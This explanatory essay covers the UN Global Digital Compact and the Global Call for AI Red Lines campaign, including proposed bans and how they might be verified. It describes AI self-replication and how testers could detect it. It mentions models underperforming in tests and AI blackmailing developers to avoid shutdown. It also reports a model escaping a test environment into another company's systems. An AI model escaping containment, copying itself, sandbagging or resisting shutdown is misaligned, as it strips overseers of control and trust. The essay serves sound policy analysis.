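Governments were aware of frontier risk. In the week they adopted the Compact, Guterres told the General Assembly that the world faced two existential threats, climate change and the rapid advance of technology, "in particular, artificial intelligence", as Just Security reported. President Joe Biden spoke of AI's "profound risks". The UN was the only forum where every country could discuss these risks. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance had argued that a handful of large corporations lead frontier AI development and that any one nation would struggle to regulate them, which is a reason for an international response.

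The charge of failure rests mainly on comparing the 2023 requests with the final text. Digital rights groups did not make this charge when they criticised the adopted Compact, and some people close to the requests had come to favour a different role for the UN. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., August 2024) argued that no single institution could handle both AI in general and the risks of the most advanced systems. Its co-authors, who did not necessarily agree with every point, included Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, the contact for the Future of Life Institute's submission.

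At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio led the work and presented an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Pouget and colleagues wanted a separate body, led by independent scientists who could work quickly, to continue these reports every year. The UN would produce broader reports on AI's benefits and risks, which governments would help to write over several years. This would be slow, like the work of the IPCC, which typically takes five to seven years over its reports and has governments approve the summaries line by line. But governments would find it harder to dismiss a report they had helped to write.

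This is a good reason for the UN not to copy the safety summits' work, but a weaker one for states to leave frontier risk out of the Compact entirely. They could have recognised the danger in a sentence and left the technical assessment to others. The division of labour also depended on a process that had a one-year mandate and involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich. The UN did not follow the advice. Its Scientific Panel, which has independent members and reports annually, is closer to what Pouget and colleagues recommended for the separate body. They had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the content on risk and still fail to win governments' support.

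Developing countries' priorities better explain the Compact's choice of risks. Many governments worried more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. The vice president of Côte d'Ivoire and the president of Sierra Leone welcomed the Compact as a step towards AI that serves everyone, and Google's chief executive had warned at the Action Days of an AI divide. Pouget and colleagues expected a narrow focus on advanced AI to frustrate low-income countries, as well as China and France, which wanted to build up their own AI industries. Not all rich countries wanted more emphasis on danger either. Ireland's representative on the expert panel for Bengio's interim report complained that the report's tone was "excessively negative".

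Countries can care about both access to AI and its safety. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, warned the General Assembly about AI's dangers, and countries without AI companies would have little protection if a model built elsewhere caused a disaster. The Compact could have included a paragraph on frontier risk without dropping any of those on capacity-building.

The need for consensus made every addition harder. In the United Nations record of the adoption meeting, the speaker who urged states to support the texts said they "embody compromise on the part of all sides", while Russia's representative complained that negotiators had not reached the consensus they had promised. With so many governments to satisfy, vague wording such as "not yet fully known" was easier to keep than wording that named a danger. But the need for consensus is a less convincing excuse for the gap that digital rights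 groups identified, since the General Assembly had already adopted stronger language on technologies incompatible with human rights.

The Panel's mandate is the strongest defence of the text. States asked it for "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" and excluded no civilian risk, so its members can study loss of control or biological misuse without further permission. They may well do this better than diplomats could have in 2024. A list of dangers in the Compact would soon have become outdated, whereas a broad mandate lets scientists change their emphasis as the evidence changes.

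The Compact's lack of practical measures is more serious than the gaps in its wording, however, because the Panel can only assess what it can find out. Independent audits would probably have been too much to expect from a non-binding agreement among 193 states. Sharing information about AI incidents would have been much easier, and participants in the Future of Life Institute consultation had suggested that the UN build an accident database from the reports it already compiles on individual countries. Digital rights groups could have used such records to document abuses, and AI safety researchers to spot early signs of larger failures. Poorer countries had as much to gain, because AI incidents there often go underreported, as the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance pointed out.

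## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Compact did not prohibit any use of AI. On 22 September 2025, exactly a year after its adoption, the journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international prohibitions. She spoke in New York at a meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary, during the General Assembly's high-level week. The campaign's signatories urged governments to agree internationally on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, and wanted these limits to be operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

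### Organisers and signatories

Three non-profit and academic groups organised the call: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris, The Future Society, which advises governments on AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026 the campaign's website listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, were early signatories.

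Several senior employees of AI companies signed as individuals, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist; Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. None of their employers signed. One developer of large language models, the Chinese company Z.ai, signed as a company.

Most of the signatory organisations work on AI safety or AI policy. Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, also signed, but ARTICLE 19 and Access Now are not on the list. Their absence is a little surprising because both had backed the demand that states give up technologies incompatible with human rights.

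### What counts as a red line

The organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Governments would agree on red lines internationally, and developers could not justify crossing one by pointing to benefits or safeguards.

A risk threshold is a level of danger or capability at which a developer has to take precautions. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, a threshold would still allow the company to release it after adding strong enough protections, while a red line would prohibit releasing any model that gives such help.

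A voluntary commitment may be as strict as a red line, but the company that makes it decides what it means. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, requires it to halt development of models with critical cyber-attack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI judges when a model has reached that level, and it can rewrite the rule. The campaigners want governments to harmonise and enforce such rules.

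The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not always distinguish red lines from risk thresholds. It cites the Seoul thresholds as a precedent for red lines, and one of its suggested next steps is to turn company pledges into "shared risk thresholds".

The campaign's website gives ten examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them. Six restrict how people may use AI, including for mass surveillance, social scoring and delegating the launch of nuclear weapons, and four restrict what AI systems themselves may do or be capable of, such as helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The list combines concerns that digital rights groups and AI safety organisations had mostly raised separately during the Compact negotiations. It also includes military uses, which the Compact excludes. Leaving the final choice to scientists and diplomats made it easier to gather signatures, but the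 signatories have agreed only that there should be red lines, not which ones.

Enforcement would have three levels. A treaty would set common rules. National regulators would license and audit advanced systems and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance independently.

### Example: AI that impersonates a human

The website's version of this red line prohibits AI systems that deceive people into believing they are dealing with a human. A company could still use a human-sounding voice for customer service if it told callers they were talking to a machine.

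Supporters of the campaign describe two other versions in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. One would forbid people from using AI to mimic someone, as when a fraudster clones a relative's voice. The other would require developers to build AI systems that never claim to be a real person or to be physically present, even if a user tells them to.

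The versions would prohibit different things. A rule against deception would let a chatbot speak as a human character at a novelist's request, because the novelist is not deceived, but a strict rule against claiming to be human might prohibit this. A ban on mimicry could prohibit even a parody that nobody would mistake for the real person.

The rule for AI systems would be the easiest to check. Before release, auditors could ask a model thousands of times whether it is human, including after instructing it to lie, and count the false answers. After release, they could pose as customers and ask again. Voice cloning is harder to detect, because a criminal can run a freely available model on a private computer and the police may learn of it only from the victim.

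National regulators and police would handle most enforcement. They could fine a company whose chatbot pretends to be human, and prosecute fraudsters. An international agreement would help most when the fraudster and the victim are in different countries.

### Example: AI that replicates itself

The second example would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This would rule out a model that could obtain its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), rent a server and start another copy without anyone's approval. An engineer could still copy a model to another data centre, or tell the model to do it.

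This wording bans the ability to replicate as well as the act. Many useful AI agents can copy files and rent computing power, and some might manage to replicate if they gained access to their own weights. Read literally, the ban could cover agents that have never tried to replicate. A ban on the act alone would be narrower, but a regulator could apply it only after an unauthorised copy existed.

Testers could use a sealed network to check whether a model can copy itself. They could give it a stand-in for its weights and a small budget, then record how far it gets in moving the file, paying for a server and running the copy. To detect actual copying, developers and cloud companies could watch for large outgoing transfers and unexplained processor use. Neither method is foolproof. For example, a model may perform worse in a test than it would with better tools.

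A breach of a red line could happen inside a company before it releases the model, so inspectors would need access to systems in training and internal use. National regulators could make this access a condition of a licence, and the international body could check that they all apply the same test. Penalties would be of little use once copies of a model were running in several countries, so most enforcement would have to happen before then.

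The ban on self-improvement is less precise. If a company approves a project in which a model helps build its successor, it is unclear whether the company has authorised every change the model makes. Negotiators would have to decide how closely people must supervise such work.

### The case for prohibitions

The main argument for red lines is that some harms are irreversible. A fine may persuade a company to stop misusing personal data, but it cannot restore human control over an AI system once that control is lost. For such harms, supporters want developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the limits.

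Competition is another reason, because a company that abandons a dangerous project on its own may lose business to a rival that continues. Governments similarly fear falling behind rival countries. A ban that everyone accepts would remove the advantage of continuing. The organisers call red lines the "lowest common denominator", meaning that states could agree on them even if they disagree about the rest of AI policy.

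Supporters of the call also point to earlier agreements. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. This shows that rivals can accept intrusive verification, but AI models would be harder to verify than chemical stockpiles. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile and watch its destruction, but a model is a file that its owner can copy in secret.

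### The main objections

Some proposed prohibitions are too vague to enforce. The OECD post uses the example of a ban on AI that seeks power. An AI system may ask for more computing power just to finish a task its user has given it. The post suggests that regulators first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This could work for self-replication, which involves identifiable steps, but it is less convincing for power-seeking. The post tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that gives the system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which could include installing a useful program.

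Verification is harder still, because developers cannot fully explain why their models produce particular outputs and users keep finding prompts that get around safeguards. The writers concede that many developers of today's language models probably could not prove that their systems will not cross a red line. They reply that society should set the standard according to the protection it needs, as it does for nuclear power, and that developers who cannot meet it must design safer systems.

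This reply is consistent, but it makes red lines far more restrictive than the campaign's website implies. The organisers present them as a practical step that lets "safe innovation" continue. If developers must prove that a model will never cross a line, whatever a user types, regulators might have to keep most current language models off the market.

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes a less demanding standard. It also puts the burden of proof on developers, but lets them meet it with either mathematical proofs or "rigorous empirical evaluations". Governments are more likely to agree to this standard, but a model could pass its tests and still cross the line later, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to prevent irreversible harm.

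Countries may also sign an agreement and cheat, or refuse to sign for fear that others will cheat. The organisers answer that no government wants a catastrophe that crosses borders, and that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms control during the Cold War. They also cite the 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. That understanding is encouraging, but it was easy to reach because neither government was proposing to give up such control. A limit on self-improving AI would require both to forgo what they may see as a decisive advantage. Z.ai and several Chinese research institutes signed the call, which shows some interest in China but does not bind its government.

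The United States is the most immediate obstacle. Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. President Donald Trump rejected global control again in September 2026. Supporters can reply that red lines do not require a world regulator, because each country would enforce them under its own laws. Texas, New York and California have already legislated against some harmful uses or behaviours of AI, according to the OECD post. But the campaigners also want an international body to inspect AI systems, and the American government is least likely to accept that part.

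The organisers also answer that a coalition of willing countries could go first. Most of the world banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997, although the largest military powers did not join. Each country that joined removed some of the danger, but a treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies that build the most capable models. Its members could put some pressure on those companies by barring prohibited systems from their markets, but they could not inspect a model that an American or Chinese company uses only internally.

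### What happened in 2026

On their website, the organisers report that they spoke with diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months. The same six dangers came up at every workshop:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

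The organisers see this as a sign of possible convergence, but it is fairly weak evidence. People who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, and governments that agree on a list of dangers may still disagree about what to ban.

Their account of political support is also generous. The leaders they list as having backed binding international guardrails include US Vice President JD Vance, whose government opposes global control of AI, and Pope Francis, who died five months before the campaign began.

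The campaign gained a prominent supporter within the UN on 7 September 2026, when Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He told the Human Rights Council that an AI system is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

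A week later Türk, the UN's most senior human rights official, wrote in an open letter that company self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He was now treating loss of control, which digital rights groups had not raised in 2024, as a reason for prohibitions.

Government leaders were more cautious. On 21 September, leaders of some 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would provide much of the enforcement mechanism the campaigners want. But the leaders did not propose any prohibitions,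 and crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect (which organises meetings on AI safety) welcomed the leaders' call three days later. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they recalled the end-of-2026 deadline and asked all governments to "open negotiations on international thresholds". They also wanted governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, "until it can be done safely". This is a conditional limit, not a red line as the campaign defines it. It may be easier to negotiate because governments would not have to give up the technology permanently.

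President Emmanuel Macron of France then brought governments and companies together for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations. The declaration remained open, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

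The Paris signatories named loss of control as a risk, which states had not done in the Compact. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. This comes close to one of the campaign's examples, a ban on developing AI that people cannot immediately switch off. But the companies did not promise to abandon a model if they could not guarantee a shutdown, and they agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

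CeSIA, which helped organise the campaign for red lines, said that the Paris Call was weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories had set no shared limits on risk. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and on ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).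 He repeated his request for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but asked for no equivalent prohibitions on civilian AI. On his timetable the framework would be ready in November 2027, almost a year after the campaign's deadline. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it.

### Where the deadline stands

As of 5 December 2026, governments have not reached the agreement the campaigners asked for, and with less than four weeks left they will almost certainly miss the deadline. The campaigners' suggested next steps were always more modest than the call itself. They hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that the Global Dialogue would summarise a fuller set in July. By the end of the year, they hoped that either the General Assembly would begin work on a resolution inviting negotiations or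 a group of willing countries would start negotiating a treaty. The leaders who signed the September call came closest to this, but they agreed only to explore an institution. Neither they nor the signatories of the Paris Call opened negotiations on red lines.
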